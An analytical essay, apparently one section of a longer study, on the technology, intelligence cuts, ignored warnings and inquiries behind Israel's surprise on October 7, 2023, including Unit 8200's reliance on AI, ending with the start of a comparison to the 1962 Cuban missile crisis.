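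## What technology did Israel rely on before October 7, 2023, and what did it miss?

On Saturday, October 7, 2023, thousands of fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that had ruled the Gaza Strip since 2007, crossed into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages back to Gaza. Hamas had trained for the attack within view of Israeli cameras, whereas al-Qaeda directed its 2001 attacks from Afghanistan, where the United States had no official presence.

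The October 7 attack surprised Israel more completely than the 1973 attack did. On the eve of the 1973 war, Israel's leaders were urgently discussing a possible attack, as Milshtein (2026) points out in *50 years and one day*. In 2023, the attack itself, its scale and the front it came from all surprised them.

There is less public evidence about October 7 than about the attacks of 1973 or 2001. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack, and that critics of the government warned the delay raised the risk of lost evidence and confused testimony. Most of the available information comes from the army's investigations of itself, anonymous officers and journalists.

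### The barrier

Israel put up its first fence around Gaza in 1971 and replaced it in 1994 with one that carried cameras and sensors. It expanded the system again around 2005, when it withdrew its settlers and soldiers, according to New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure*. The latest version, finished in 2021, was six metres high and cost about $1.5 billion. An underground wall blocked tunnels. Cameras, radar and motion sensors covered the approaches, and young female conscripts watched the footage on screens. Israel also used drones, satellites and balloons for surveillance, and soldiers could fire machine guns mounted on the border by remote control.

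Israel had strategic and social reasons for preferring technology to soldiers. Isaac Ben-Israel, a general who soon afterwards headed the country's defence research agency, argued in 1997 that Israel should invest in areas where it was already ahead and draw its enemies into high-technology war. American Affairs' *The IDF's Cult of Technology*, a critical essay on the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), adds that technology suited a society that had become less willing to serve in combat units or accept casualties.

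Few troops stood behind the fence. Hanauer and Connell count three battalions at the Gaza border on October 7 and 35 in the West Bank. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, put the numbers at two and 32. Accounts of troop movements in the last days before the attack differ more. New Lines Magazine says three battalions moved from the Gaza border to the West Bank, while a press report that Hanauer and Connell cite mentions the transfer of two commando companies.

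It is less clear that the barrier caused the troops to leave. New Lines Magazine argues that policymakers judged the system a success after years without a major attack, so they cut forces near the border and disarmed local security teams. Hanauer and Connell put more weight on politics. Violence in the West Bank was rising, and Jewish settlers there were an important constituency for parties in the governing coalition.

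The two explanations are compatible. Protecting settlers took soldiers and police on the ground, whereas Israel expected mainly rockets from Gaza, which its Iron Dome anti-missile system could shoot down. Israel needed troops in the West Bank regardless of its technology, but the technology made it seem safe to guard Gaza with fewer. A planning paper that gave the barrier as a reason for stationing fewer troops near Gaza would be much better evidence, but neither account cites one.

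The barrier's earlier performance also encouraged trust in it. Krämer (2025), in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*, recounts that after eleven days of fighting in May 2021, the army announced that the underground wall had reduced infiltration to a minimum. That may have been true of tunnels, but the fighting did not test the fence against a mass assault above ground. Colonel Yehuda Vach had warned in an army journal in 2019 that the fence "creates an illusion" of safety.

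### How Hamas broke through

Israeli intelligence had held a copy of Hamas's invasion plan, which it code-named Jericho Wall, for more than a year. The plan called for drones to knock out security cameras and communications equipment before fighters attacked army bases and kibbutzim, the communal villages near the border, and Hamas did almost exactly that on October 7.

Hamas fighters had studied the border surveillance system closely and mapped its weak points. New Lines Magazine reports that Hamas assigned about 200 special operatives to knock out cameras and wireless towers. Cheap drones dropped explosives on some of the cameras and towers. Hanauer and Connell say that Hamas destroyed the border sensors or cut their power at once. Under cover of a huge rocket barrage, other fighters blew holes in the fence, and bulldozers widened them for vehicles. Jones and Pinfold count at least 60 breaches.

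Destroying a few towers did so much damage because many other parts of the system depended on them. A remote-controlled gun needs a camera to show the operator a target and a link to carry the order to fire. When the towers went down, working guns became useless and outposts lost contact with their command centres. Adding more guns that depended on the same towers would not have prevented this common-cause failure.

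*IDF probe* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes the army's inquiry into the attack on Paga, an outpost near Kibbutz Be'eri. The rockets began at 6:29 a.m., and soldiers moved into a fortified dining hall, their assigned assembly point. Tanks drove to positions along the border, where Hamas hit them with anti-tank missiles and an explosive dropped from a drone. At 6:55, nine fighters entered the outpost through the gate for armoured vehicles.

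Hamas also struck intelligence-gathering systems in Paga's sector and disabled equipment that could have given the defenders a significant advantage. But the inquiry also found weaknesses that had little to do with sensors. The soldiers were short of weapons and had trained mainly for disturbances at the fence, not for a large raid. Key commanders died early, and most air strikes were ineffective because pilots and ground troops coordinated badly. Eighteen soldiers died in the fighting across the area.

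American Affairs describes two explanations for the collapse. One is that a network of interdependent parts was bound to be fragile because damage to one part could spread to the others. The other is that the technology was sound but the army misused it, expecting sensors and guns to replace troops when they could only support them. The network was fragile, but the army could have made it less so with backup links and a plan for operating without the sensors. Hanauer and Connell say it is unclear whether the army had such a plan or had assessed how vulnerable the sensors were.

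By their estimate, even a system that worked perfectly would have given only a few minutes' notice. That might have saved many lives at the outposts, but it was too little time for battalions to arrive from the West Bank, so the defence still depended on Israeli intelligence detecting the attack hours or days earlier.

### What Israel had stopped collecting

Israel found it harder to recruit human sources after it left Gaza in 2005 and Hamas took over in 2007. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, was responsible for running agents there, but it lost easy access to the territory. Limits on the number of Gazans allowed to work in Israel also reduced its chances to meet potential informers. Military Intelligence's own agent-running unit, Unit 504, shifted its focus to Lebanon, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

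Ami Ayalon, a former head of the Shin Bet, said that its human sources "did not deliver the goods". Still, the size of the loss is uncertain because, as Jones and Pinfold point out, nobody outside the services knows how many agents Israel had in Gaza in 2023. At least one source warned of an attack shortly before it happened, but Shin Bet managers judged the report unimportant.

Israel also reduced its signals intelligence on Gaza. In 2021, intelligence officials cut the number of people working on Gaza in Unit 8200, Military Intelligence's signals unit, and stopped collecting there overnight and at weekends. About a year before the attack, the unit also stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies, which it considered a waste of effort. On October 7, Israelis found handheld radios on the bodies of attackers, who had used them to coordinate the assault.

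The attack began early on a Saturday that was also a Jewish holiday, when the unit's coverage of Gaza was at its weakest. There is no sign that Hamas knew the unit's working hours. Its plan called for attacking on a holiday or the Sabbath, which it could have chosen simply because fewer soldiers would be on duty.

Listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies might have helped, but it is unclear how much. The radios probably carried chatter from training exercises, which Unit 8200 had already detected by other means. Signs of an attack on the final night would have been more valuable, but the fighters may not have used their radios before they moved.

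Military Intelligence also gave up much of its open-source work. Its Hatzav unit read Arabic-language social media and, to a lesser extent, official media. The army lowered the rank of Hatzav's commander in 2016 and closed the unit in December 2021.

Two of the three cuts were to the monitoring of electronic communications and online material. The resources went mostly to other targets, such as Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Hanauer and Connell describe how Israel, with few human sources, came to depend more on technical collection in Gaza and then moved some of that collection elsewhere as well. The cuts fit better with a decision that Gaza didn't matter much than with the idea that spending on sensors displaces spending on spies.

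Much of the intelligence Israel still collected in Gaza was for targeting. The army knew the locations of bases, tunnels and rocket launch sites, and what weapons Hamas had. Such information helps an air force choose what to bomb, but gives little idea of when or why an opponent will use its weapons.

### What Hamas let Israel hear

Hamas knew that Israel monitored Gaza's communications. Wirtz reports that the group planned the raid through couriers and landlines. It used the monitored channels to appear peaceful.

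Jones and Pinfold write that in successive rounds of fighting with Hamas, Israel tried to limit damage to Gaza's mobile phone network so that it could keep listening. They think Hamas likely exploited this by telling the eavesdroppers what they expected to hear, that Hamas was deterred and could manage only small raids. How often Hamas staged such conversations isn't public, so their use of "likely" is reasonable.

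Hamas's deception worked partly because, like the German display around Cologne in 1944, it supported what the defender already believed. Israel was letting Qatar send money to Gaza and had allowed more Gazans to work in Israel, and Israeli officials believed that Hamas wanted to keep these benefits. They also thought the 2021 fighting had hurt Hamas badly. According to the army's later inquiries, Hamas drew the opposite lesson, because it had gained support in the region without provoking a major ground invasion.

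October 7 is therefore a better example of an opponent adapting to sensors than either the Ardennes or the Yom Kippur War. Hamas knew roughly what Israel could intercept and changed its habits accordingly, while Israel kept treating what it intercepted as representative of Hamas's thinking. Even so, Hamas kept the plan so secret that most human agents would have missed it too.

Hamas fighters trained in the open, and Israeli sentries and listeners noticed. Hours before the attack, technical collection also showed that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. They had done so before earlier exercises, so senior officers assumed that this was another exercise.

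### Unit 8200 and artificial intelligence

Brigadier General Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200 with strong views about AI. In *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), a book he published under a pseudonym, he predicted that within five years AI could replace 80% of intelligence analysts who specialised in foreign languages. He also imagined "smart borders" watched by advanced surveillance systems.

Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* recounts a December 2024 Washington Post investigation of his command. According to the Post, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, twice the share of ten years earlier. The Post reported that this shift had displaced Arabic experts, among others, and that officers critical of AI had lost their posts. Some former commanders privately complained of a "religious attitude toward AI".

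The 60% figure doesn't show how many Arabic speakers the unit lost. If engineers and technologists rose from 30% to 60% of the staff, everyone else fell from 70% to 40%. The unit would have had to grow by 75% to keep the same number of other staff. New Lines Magazine says the unit grew explosively in recent years, but gives no figures. Sariel also can't be responsible for the whole change, since some of it must have come before he took over in 2020.

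Speech-to-text software is the best-documented use of AI in Unit 8200's listening work. According to American Affairs, the unit introduced it in 2014 to relieve overworked listeners by processing large numbers of unimportant conversations and leaving the important ones to people. Senior officers later saw it as a substitute for the listeners, although it struggled with muffled recordings and translated idioms literally.

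In 2021 the unit tested a newer AI product. Sources inside the unit told a journalist that human analysts had quietly improved the results before the managers who approved the product saw them. An officer put the software's success rate at "50-50 on a good day", but did not say whether he meant words, sentences or whole conversations. These serious allegations come from anonymous people in a unit that had just failed badly, which is a reason for caution.

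Roni Numa, a retired major general, gave similar testimony under his own name in July 2026. The chief of staff had appointed him to investigate how the army had handled the Jericho Wall plan. He said he was "very shocked to discover" that on October 7 serious people in the units thought speech-to-text software could replace the listeners. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that he contrasted the software with an Arabist, who understands the culture as well as the words.

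Numa's statement carries more weight than the anonymous ones because he had official access to the people and documents involved. But he was describing what some officers believed. He didn't say how many listeners the unit had replaced, or that the software had missed a conversation about the attack. He made the remarks at a museum event while his investigation was still under way.

Neither Ynet's account of the Post investigation nor American Affairs identifies such a conversation. If the real planning went through couriers and wired phones, the software had little of it to mistranslate. A fluent Arabic speaker who knew Hamas well might still have sensed that some reassuring conversations were staged, which is much harder to do from a literal transcript.

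The Post investigation also reports that Hamas members sometimes said "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and the automated system had trouble distinguishing them from people discussing fruit. One insider doubted that anyone sifting through a thousand intercepts a day would want to see every mention of watermelon. Ignoring the word would reduce false alarms but miss references to bombs.

A former senior officer told the newspaper that intelligence reports often didn't make clear whether a finding came from a human source or from AI, which would have mattered in deciding how far to trust it. A commander who knows that software translated a recording can ask someone to listen to it again.

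Two former senior officers told the Post that growing reliance on AI was a key reason Israel was unprepared. They said the emphasis on technological findings made it harder for analysts to get warnings to top commanders. Unit 8200 had long let junior analysts go over their superiors' heads with a warning, and some people feared this custom had weakened.

This could well be true of the unit in general, but it explains little about the best-known warning of 2023, in which a sergeant in Unit 8200 reported that Hamas was rehearsing an invasion. Her message reached the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, and a senior officer called the scenario imaginary. No published account says that he relied on an AI system to make that judgement.

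Most of the public debate about Israeli military AI concerns targeting. A system called the Gospel searches large stores of data and recommends tunnels, rockets and other military targets to strike. The army also uses a system called Lavender in its targeting work. One military source told the Post that image recognition had cut a week's work to 30 minutes. The army used these systems heavily after October 7, when it had run through its existing targets. Whether they led to too many civilian deaths is an important question, but the answer wouldn't show whether AI had weakened warning before the attack. In its published reply to the Post, the army also focused on targeting, saying that its tools had reduced civilian harm.

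Israel had used AI to anticipate attacks before. In 2015 and 2016, young Palestinians who belonged to no organisation carried out a wave of stabbings and car-rammings. Israeli agencies built a profile of earlier attackers from their social backgrounds and online behaviour. Software then searched databases of phone locations, online activity and other personal information, and flagged anyone whose behaviour was unusual and matched the profile.

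The security services called the system a great success because the violence subsided within months. That is weak evidence, since the wave might have been ending anyway. The method also suited lone attackers, some of whom posted threats or religious verses shortly before they acted. Hamas's commanders, by contrast, were trying hard to leave no electronic trace.

American Affairs nevertheless argues that the experience strengthened enthusiasm for data-driven methods. In 2017 Milshtein warned that such methods gave intelligence researchers the "illusion that they understand reality" from their offices. He worried mainly that they were losing knowledge of Palestinian language, history and culture.

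The public evidence that AI weakened warning before October 7 therefore consists of staffing figures, complaints about translation and the opinions of former officers. No one has published the output of a warning system that wrongly rated an attack from Gaza as unlikely, or shown that an officer dismissed a correct report because it conflicted with a machine's output. Such records may exist, since most details of the unit's software remain secret.

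### What the army's inquiries found

The army's first full set of inquiries, published in February 2025, concluded that Military Intelligence had held the same view of Hamas for years without anyone seriously challenging it. According to Krämer, the inquiries found that nobody had discussed "what if we're wrong?" Tamir Hayman, who headed Military Intelligence until 2021, said the inquiries explained much of what had happened but not why.

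Israeli commentators blamed technology more directly. Yossi Yehoshua, a newspaper's military correspondent, wrote that the country's leaders had become "addicted" to sophisticated intelligence and complacent as a result. Some writing from before the attack suggests overconfidence. "Intelligence Supremacy in the Digital Age", a 2018 article co-written by Herzi Halevi, predicted that digital superiority would decide wars. Halevi was head of Military Intelligence at the time and chief of staff on October 7. But an article about future wars doesn't show what he relied on when he assessed Hamas five years later.

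Blaise Misztal, an American policy analyst whom Military Intelligence briefed on its AI in 2021, told the Post that Israeli officials believed their sensors gave them a "very good picture" of what was happening inside Gaza. They did know a great deal about Hamas's tunnels and weapons, but they seem to have mistaken that for knowledge of its intentions.

In November 2025 a committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general who had commanded Israel's southern front, reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. It found that the surprise didn't result from a lack of information, and that the army had direct intelligence that "could and should have led to an alert" (Lappin, 2025, *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'*). This counts against the claim that gaps in collection alone caused the surprise, including those left by the cuts.

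An undated Walla exclusive, *הפתק בכיס של סינוואר, ומה שלא נכתב בו* ("The note in Sinwar's pocket, and what wasn't written in it"), describes Military Intelligence's inquiries into its own failure to see the attack coming and its efforts to avoid being lulled by another conception.

The inquiries offer stronger evidence that Israel's defence depended on warning. The Turgeman committee found that the army's Operations Directorate had not led preparations for a war that began with a surprise attack. The air force had no effective response to low-flying threats such as drones and paragliders, and the navy failed to secure the coast at the start. Both could have responded faster with an earlier alert. The soldiers at Paga had also prepared for the wrong kind of attack.

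Doron Avital, a former commander of an elite Israeli unit, told Lappin that reliance on technology had eroded basic habits such as the dawn alert, in which soldiers get up early to guard their positions. But soldiers at the Paga outpost did carry out the required dawn procedure on October 7. It was not enough for an undertrained company facing a mass assault, and Hamas broke into the outpost 26 minutes after the first rockets.

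Officers disagree about whose job it was to give the warning. Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer on October 7, went to court in 2026 to fight his dismissal, arguing that warning of war was "not the responsibility of division intelligence". The army replied that warning was part of his job, along with collecting and analysing intelligence in the sector. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) reports that the court rejected his claims. Amidror had an interest in defining his duties narrowly, and the army had an interest in blaming individuals. But if he did see his job that way before the attack, he was relying on someone else to warn of war, even though he was the intelligence officer closest to the border.

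## Was October 7 a failure of technology or of judgement?

Several Israelis warned their superiors that Hamas was preparing to invade, some of them more than a year before the attack. If the intercepts and cameras provided a correct warning and senior officers rejected it, the failure seems to have been one of judgement. But trust in the border fence and the intercepts may have made the warnings easy for officers to reject, in which case technology contributed to the bad judgement.

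### The warnings

Israel had obtained Jericho Wall, Hamas's 40-page invasion plan. Hanauer and Connell report that the heads of Military Intelligence and of the Southern Command, which covers Gaza, were briefed on it in May 2022. That July the Gaza Division's intelligence officer gave senior commanders a presentation called "The Mass Invasion Plan of Hamas" and told them that such an invasion was the gravest threat they faced. The commanders thought Hamas was incapable of it. Israeli assessments allowed for an invasion by a few dozen fighters at most, and officials called the plan aspirational. Nobody told analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was carrying it out.

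Accounts conflict over who knew about the plan. Israel's Channel 12 reported that Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, had seen it. A former commander of the unit said that Sariel didn't know of it on October 7, although the unit had obtained it. Channel 12 also reported that nobody had shown it to the army's top leadership, the prime minister or the defence minister. But Israel's leaders were familiar with the idea of an invasion. A 2016 memorandum signed by the then defence minister described an earlier Hamas attack plan, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly raised a similar threat with a parliamentary committee in 2017.

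In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, whom the Israeli press calls V, reported that battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were training twice a week, apparently to prepare for seizing kibbutzim. She called it "preparation for the real thing". A senior intelligence officer replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary" and that analysts had to separate what was for show from what was realistic.

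Israeli media reported that V's warnings led to a meeting with an intelligence officer from the Gaza Division. The division then wrote a paper warning that Hamas was planning a large-scale invasion and meant to take up to 250 hostages, almost exactly the number it took. Shortly before the attack, V wrote to several officers again, saying that the plan was no longer only on paper and that it was time to warn the nation. But she sent her warnings by email, which limited how far they spread. On October 3, Unit 8200 briefed Aharon Haliva, the head of Military Intelligence, for 90 minutes and didn't mention its own analysts' warnings about Gaza.

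The conscripts who watched the border cameras saw the same preparations. In the weeks before the attack, men in Nukhba uniforms trained almost daily against replicas of kibbutzim, observation posts and an Israeli tank. Other men walked up to the fence with maps and dug holes beside it, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. One sentry's superiors told her that these men were farmers. A commander threatened another with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense". On October 7, Hamas killed 15 of the sentries and kidnapped seven.

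Most of the sentries' accounts come from interviews after the attack, when everyone knew what the signs had meant, but Unit 8200's reports of the same drills support them. Several survivors believe that officers dismissed the sentries because they were women, and Hanauer and Connell largely agree. But the head of Military Intelligence's Devil's Advocate unit, whose job was to challenge accepted assessments, had no more success. He warned of a confrontation with Hamas in writing on September 21 and 26, and told Haliva in person on September 27.

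The Shin Bet also had a source in Gaza whom it considered credible and who warned that an attack would come in the week after Yom Kippur. The attack came 12 days after the holiday. His managers decided that if an attack really was close, "we'll receive additional intelligence", and they didn't pass his report up.

Egypt's warning is the most disputed. According to Israeli press reports, Abbas Kamel, the head of Egyptian intelligence, phoned Netanyahu in late September to warn of "a terrible operation". Netanyahu denied this. The chairman of the US House foreign affairs committee then said that Egypt had warned Israel three days before the attack, which Netanyahu's national security adviser dismissed as fake. Officials told the Financial Times that Egypt had passed on only a general concern that conditions in Gaza could lead to an explosion. If they are right, the call added little to what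 Israel's own analysts were saying.

### The alarm at Passover

An alarm in the spring may have made all these warnings harder to believe. Israeli intelligence had warned of an attack in early 2023, and the army changed its deployment around Passover in April. No attack came, and the army treated the episode as a false alarm. According to later press reports, Hamas had planned its assault for the eve of Passover and cancelled it because the Israeli movements made its leaders fear they had informers in their ranks.

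These reports describe decisions inside Hamas, which outsiders can't easily check. The episode may have made officers reluctant to pass on V's warnings, but that is a guess, since no officer has publicly given it as a reason. If the reports are true, the army lost confidence in its analysts and also failed to learn that moving troops where Hamas could see them might be enough to stop an attack.

### The night of October 6–7

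On Friday, October 6, the Gaza border was so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to write in the daily report. Hamas had organised violent protests there on Fridays during the summer. The protesters had declared their campaign over about a week before October 6, after Hamas promised Egypt to restore order, so the quiet had an innocent explanation. Hamas may have arranged the calm to reassure Israel, but that is speculation.

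Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports on the army's own investigation, which found that Military Intelligence and the Southern Command received five warning signs on the evening and night before the attack. They included dozens of phones with Israeli SIM cards being switched on in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Officers explained each sign by pointing to similar events in the past. They also knew that leaked details of a cabinet meeting suggested Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, so Hamas could simply be taking precautions.

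At about 1:30 a.m. the Shin Bet and the Southern Command alerted the office of Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff. His staff woke him at 3:30. He discussed the signs with Yaron Finkelman, head of the Southern Command, and Oded Basiuk, head of the army's Operations Directorate. Halevi asked Military Intelligence to look at its information again without assuming that Hamas didn't want war. According to Hanauer and Connell, this is the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. Haliva, who was on holiday in Eilat, received an update but didn't join the discussion. He reportedly said later that he, too, would have taken the signs for a drill and left the matter until morning.

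As a precaution, the generals told the air force to prepare two surveillance drones and raise the alert level of air defence units, but they didn't alert the ground troops. The Gaza Division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, and 157 of them died in the fighting. The air force commander didn't hear about the discussions. Netanyahu's military secretary received his first briefing at 6:15 a.m., about 15 minutes before Hamas attacked.

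The generals held back partly to protect their sources. If troops on the border had suddenly moved, Hamas might have realised that Israel could detect its covert activity. Eli Zeira had a similar reason in 1973 for leaving Israel's listening devices in Egypt switched off. In both cases officers protected a source when they most needed to use it. The army's investigators concluded that it could have increased readiness that night without exposing its sources.

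Explaining the signs one at a time also made them look weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack that night was 1% and that each sign was twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign would raise the chance only to about 2%, which an officer could reasonably set aside. Five independent signs would raise it to about 24%. The real signs probably weren't independent, because a single drill could have produced all of them, and the quiet border was evidence against an attack. But nobody made a structured assessment of the signs together, and many of the officers had seen only some of them. The investigators thought that a single authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert.

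### Four verdicts

Hanauer and Connell put most of the blame on leaders. Junior analysts and sentries picked out the right signs, noticed that they were changing and connected them to Jericho Wall, but their superiors wouldn't listen. Hanauer and Connell argue that officials would probably have prevented the conflict or significantly contained it if they had properly analysed, shared and acted on what they already had.

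The weakness of this account is its heavy reliance on press reports, many of them from people who wanted it known that they had given warnings. Hanauer and Connell also concede that analysts could point to only a handful of signs that Hamas was putting the plan into motion, and that more collection might have let them argue more convincingly. Israel had cut its collection on Gaza in the two years before the attack, so some of the leaders' doubts resulted from earlier decisions about what to collect.

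In a preliminary analysis published in 2024, Avner Barnea mainly blamed cognitive bias and a failure to interpret weak signals. This fits the night of October 6 well, since the SIM cards and rocket movements were ambiguous. It fits the summer less well, because V's message that Hamas was preparing "the real thing" was plain, and a senior officer understood it and disagreed. Bias also can't fully explain why he kept the accepted view while a sergeant in the same directorate abandoned it.

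Michel Wyss concluded that no single failure explains the surprise, and that problems accumulated among politicians and at every stage of intelligence work, from collection to passing reports upwards. This is probably the safest reading of incomplete evidence, and Wyss warns that signs that look obvious now may have been ambiguous at the time. But his account leaves open which failure a government should fix first.

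The army's investigation of the night suggests that the technology was sound and that the army pointed it at the wrong people. Unit 8200's policy was to track senior Hamas leaders but not lower-ranking commanders and fighters. Hamas had briefed only dozens of operatives when its preparations began on Friday afternoon, but hundreds knew by evening and thousands of Gazans overnight. One captured fighter said he had time to phone his family to say goodbye. "We were deaf and blind on both sides of October 7," the investigators said, according to Ynetnews. The unit could presumably have followed many of the fighters' phones, given how much it collected on other targets. The decision not to was also an error of judgement, but Unit 8200 made it years before anyone had to assess V's warning.

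### Did trust in technology make the warnings easier to dismiss?

Israeli leaders believed that Hamas didn't want a war and that it couldn't cross the border in force. The first belief had little to do with sensors. In his first public remarks on the attack, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*, Halevi said in November 2026 that the army, the Shin Bet and the politicians all thought Hamas wanted to show that it could provide for Gaza's people. He added that Hamas had worked hard to give them that impression.

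The belief about what Hamas could do is different, because it depended on Israel's border defences. Leaders doubted that Hamas could get a large force across such a closely watched border. Hanauer and Connell count overconfidence in technical collection and border defences among the causes of the surprise. An officer who is sure the fence will hold, or the cameras will show an attack in time to stop it, can watch a rehearsal for an invasion and reasonably call it posing. On this view, the senior officer's reply to V was a judgement about the fence as well as about Hamas.

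The Shin Bet's treatment of its source in Gaza is the best evidence for this argument. The managers expected more intelligence if an attack was close, so they took the absence of other reports as evidence against the one they had. That inference would have been sound if Israel had been watching Gaza closely, but Unit 8200 had cut back its listening there. The managers may not have known this. However, they spoke only of "additional intelligence", which could have meant reports from other agents.

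The argument also has a serious gap, because no published document shows an officer citing the fence or the intercepts as his reason for rejecting a warning, and the recorded reply to V mentions neither. Contempt for Hamas alone could explain why officers dismissed the warnings. Amos Harel, an Israeli military journalist, wrote that senior leaders saw Hamas's fighters as a "barefoot militia". Strong states underestimated weak enemies long before they had sensors, as Michael Handel's risk paradox predicts. Trust in technology probably made the warnings somewhat easier to dismiss, but the belief that Hamas wanted calm seems to have mattered more, and officers could have held that belief without the fence.

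### What might have changed the outcome?

Any answer is inference, including the answers of the army's investigators.

More human sources in Gaza would have increased the chance of a warning reaching Israel before the attack. A source among Hamas's leaders could have given the date, but few senior leaders knew the plan, and Israel was more likely to recruit ordinary fighters. A fighter would probably have heard about the attack on Friday evening or overnight, leaving him only hours to reach his handler. Israel already had some informers in Gaza, yet the Shin Bet doesn't seem to have received a clear report that night, although thousands of people knew. More sources might also have given the Shin Bet's managers the confirmation they were waiting for in September. But the managers had already set aside one credible source, so new ones would have helped only if officers believed them.

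If Unit 8200 had resumed monitoring Hamas's walkie-talkies for a year, it would have learned how the lower ranks normally talked and might have noticed something unusual the night before the attack. But the radios may have been silent until the fighters moved. Tracking ordinary fighters' phones would probably have helped more, because hundreds of phones gathering near the fence before dawn would have been harder to explain as a drill than dozens of new SIM cards. Still, the warning would have come only hours before the attack and gone to the same generals who had explained away the other signs.

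Taking V. seriously in July would not have revealed the date of the attack, because she didn't know it. Keeping the border on full alert until October would have been expensive, and Hamas could have waited. But the army had cheaper options. It could have listed the steps in Jericho Wall and told analysts to look for each of them. It could also have prepared to fight without its cameras and kept more troops at the border on holidays and Saturdays, when the plan called for an attack. With that plan in front of them, the generals might have interpreted the SIM cards differently.

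This seems the most promising of the three changes, because it would have made better use of signs that Israel received. It would also have required persuading someone with the power to move troops. The Gaza Division's paper on hostages shows that getting some attention wasn't enough.

Raising the alert on the ground at 4 a.m. would have been the simplest change, and it would have given the troops more than two hours. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said one hour would have been enough to alert the security squads in the border communities, block the roads and get all his fighters outside and equipped. The defenders would still have faced thousands of attackers, so an alert would probably have saved many lives without stopping the assault. If the reports about Passover are right, Hamas might even have called off the attack. By 4 a.m., though,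 it had told thousands of people about the attack, and cancelling would have meant losing its secrecy.

### No state commission yet

No independent inquiry has settled who saw Jericho Wall, what Egypt told Netanyahu, how far up V's warnings went, what the generals knew at 4 a.m., or whether officers relied on the fence when they dismissed the warnings. Testimony before a commission may be the only way to find out. After the 1973 war, it was largely testimony to the Agranat Commission that showed that Israel's leaders had taken comfort from listening devices that were switched off.

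Israeli politicians have argued for three years about who should investigate October 7. Netanyahu, who was prime minister at the time, resisted a state commission, which would be independent and have broad powers. He proposed a commission whose members politicians would choose. In July 2026 his coalition's bill for a six-member committee passed a first reading while the opposition boycotted the vote (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). Karni, Azulay and colleagues (2026, *State inquiry or 'national' panel?*) asked the parties for their positions before the election on October 27. Most opposition parties backed a state commission, while Netanyahu's Likud and several of its partners declined to say what they wanted.

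Neither Netanyahu nor his main rival, Gadi Eisenkot, won a clear majority. On November 25 the new parliament gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill from Eisenkot's Yashar party for a state commission. According to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026), the commission would have five members and must publish an interim report within a year of its creation. The bill must pass three more votes.

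The scope of the inquiry is also in dispute. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026) says that the commission would examine Netanyahu's role before the attack and the "Qatargate" affair over his aides' alleged ties to Qatar, and that the bill rejects key Likud demands. Eisenkot was chief of staff from 2015 to 2019, so a thorough inquiry could also examine decisions made under him.

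On December 4, 2026, Netanyahu offered for the first time to accept a state commission, as part of a unity government deal, if both sides agreed on the judge to lead it. Eisenkot's party replied that the offer didn't match what Netanyahu's team had said in private, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026). At that point, Israel had neither a new government nor a commission.

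## Would more spies and fewer sensors have done better?

The Yom Kippur War, September 11 and October 7 all began with a surprise, so these cases alone can't show whether a different mix of spies and sensors would have worked better. As Jervis told his students, the successes need studying too.

Intelligence successes are hard to check because agencies hide them. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) quotes Paul Pillar, a former CIA official, complaining that intelligence officers can't reveal most of their successes while their failures become public. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director in 2001, told the Joint Inquiry that his agency's successes were even harder to discuss openly. Hayden had an agency to defend, but his claim is plausible. A plotter's trial often exposes the informant, whereas an agency that has tapped a telephone has reason to keep the tap secret so it can go on listening.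 The public record therefore probably undercounts good warnings from intercepts.

Failures also leave a fuller record of missed warnings, because nobody searches the files as thoroughly when an attack doesn't happen. James Wirtz's "first law of intelligence failure", which Dahl cites in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), holds that after a surprise, somebody always finds that the intelligence was in the pipeline.

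### Cuba, 1962

In September 1962, Soviet ships secretly delivered missiles to Cuba that could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. The CIA had been photographing the whole island about twice a month from high-altitude U-2 spy planes. On August 29, a U-2 had found an SA-2 anti-aircraft battery, the type that shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. John McCone, the CIA's director, thought the Soviets had put it there to stop American reconnaissance before they brought in offensive missiles, while most officials thought it was there to defend Cuba.

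At a White House meeting on September 10, Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued that losing a U-2 over Cuba would cause an uproar at home and abroad. The CIA agreed to replace its next long flight with four short ones, which would stay offshore or cross small parts of central and eastern Cuba. According to Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, the flights continued but avoided the west of the island, which went unphotographed for 45 days. Missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, in the west, on September 17 or 18. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, is slightly wrong to write that the United States flew no U-2s over Cuba for 38 days.

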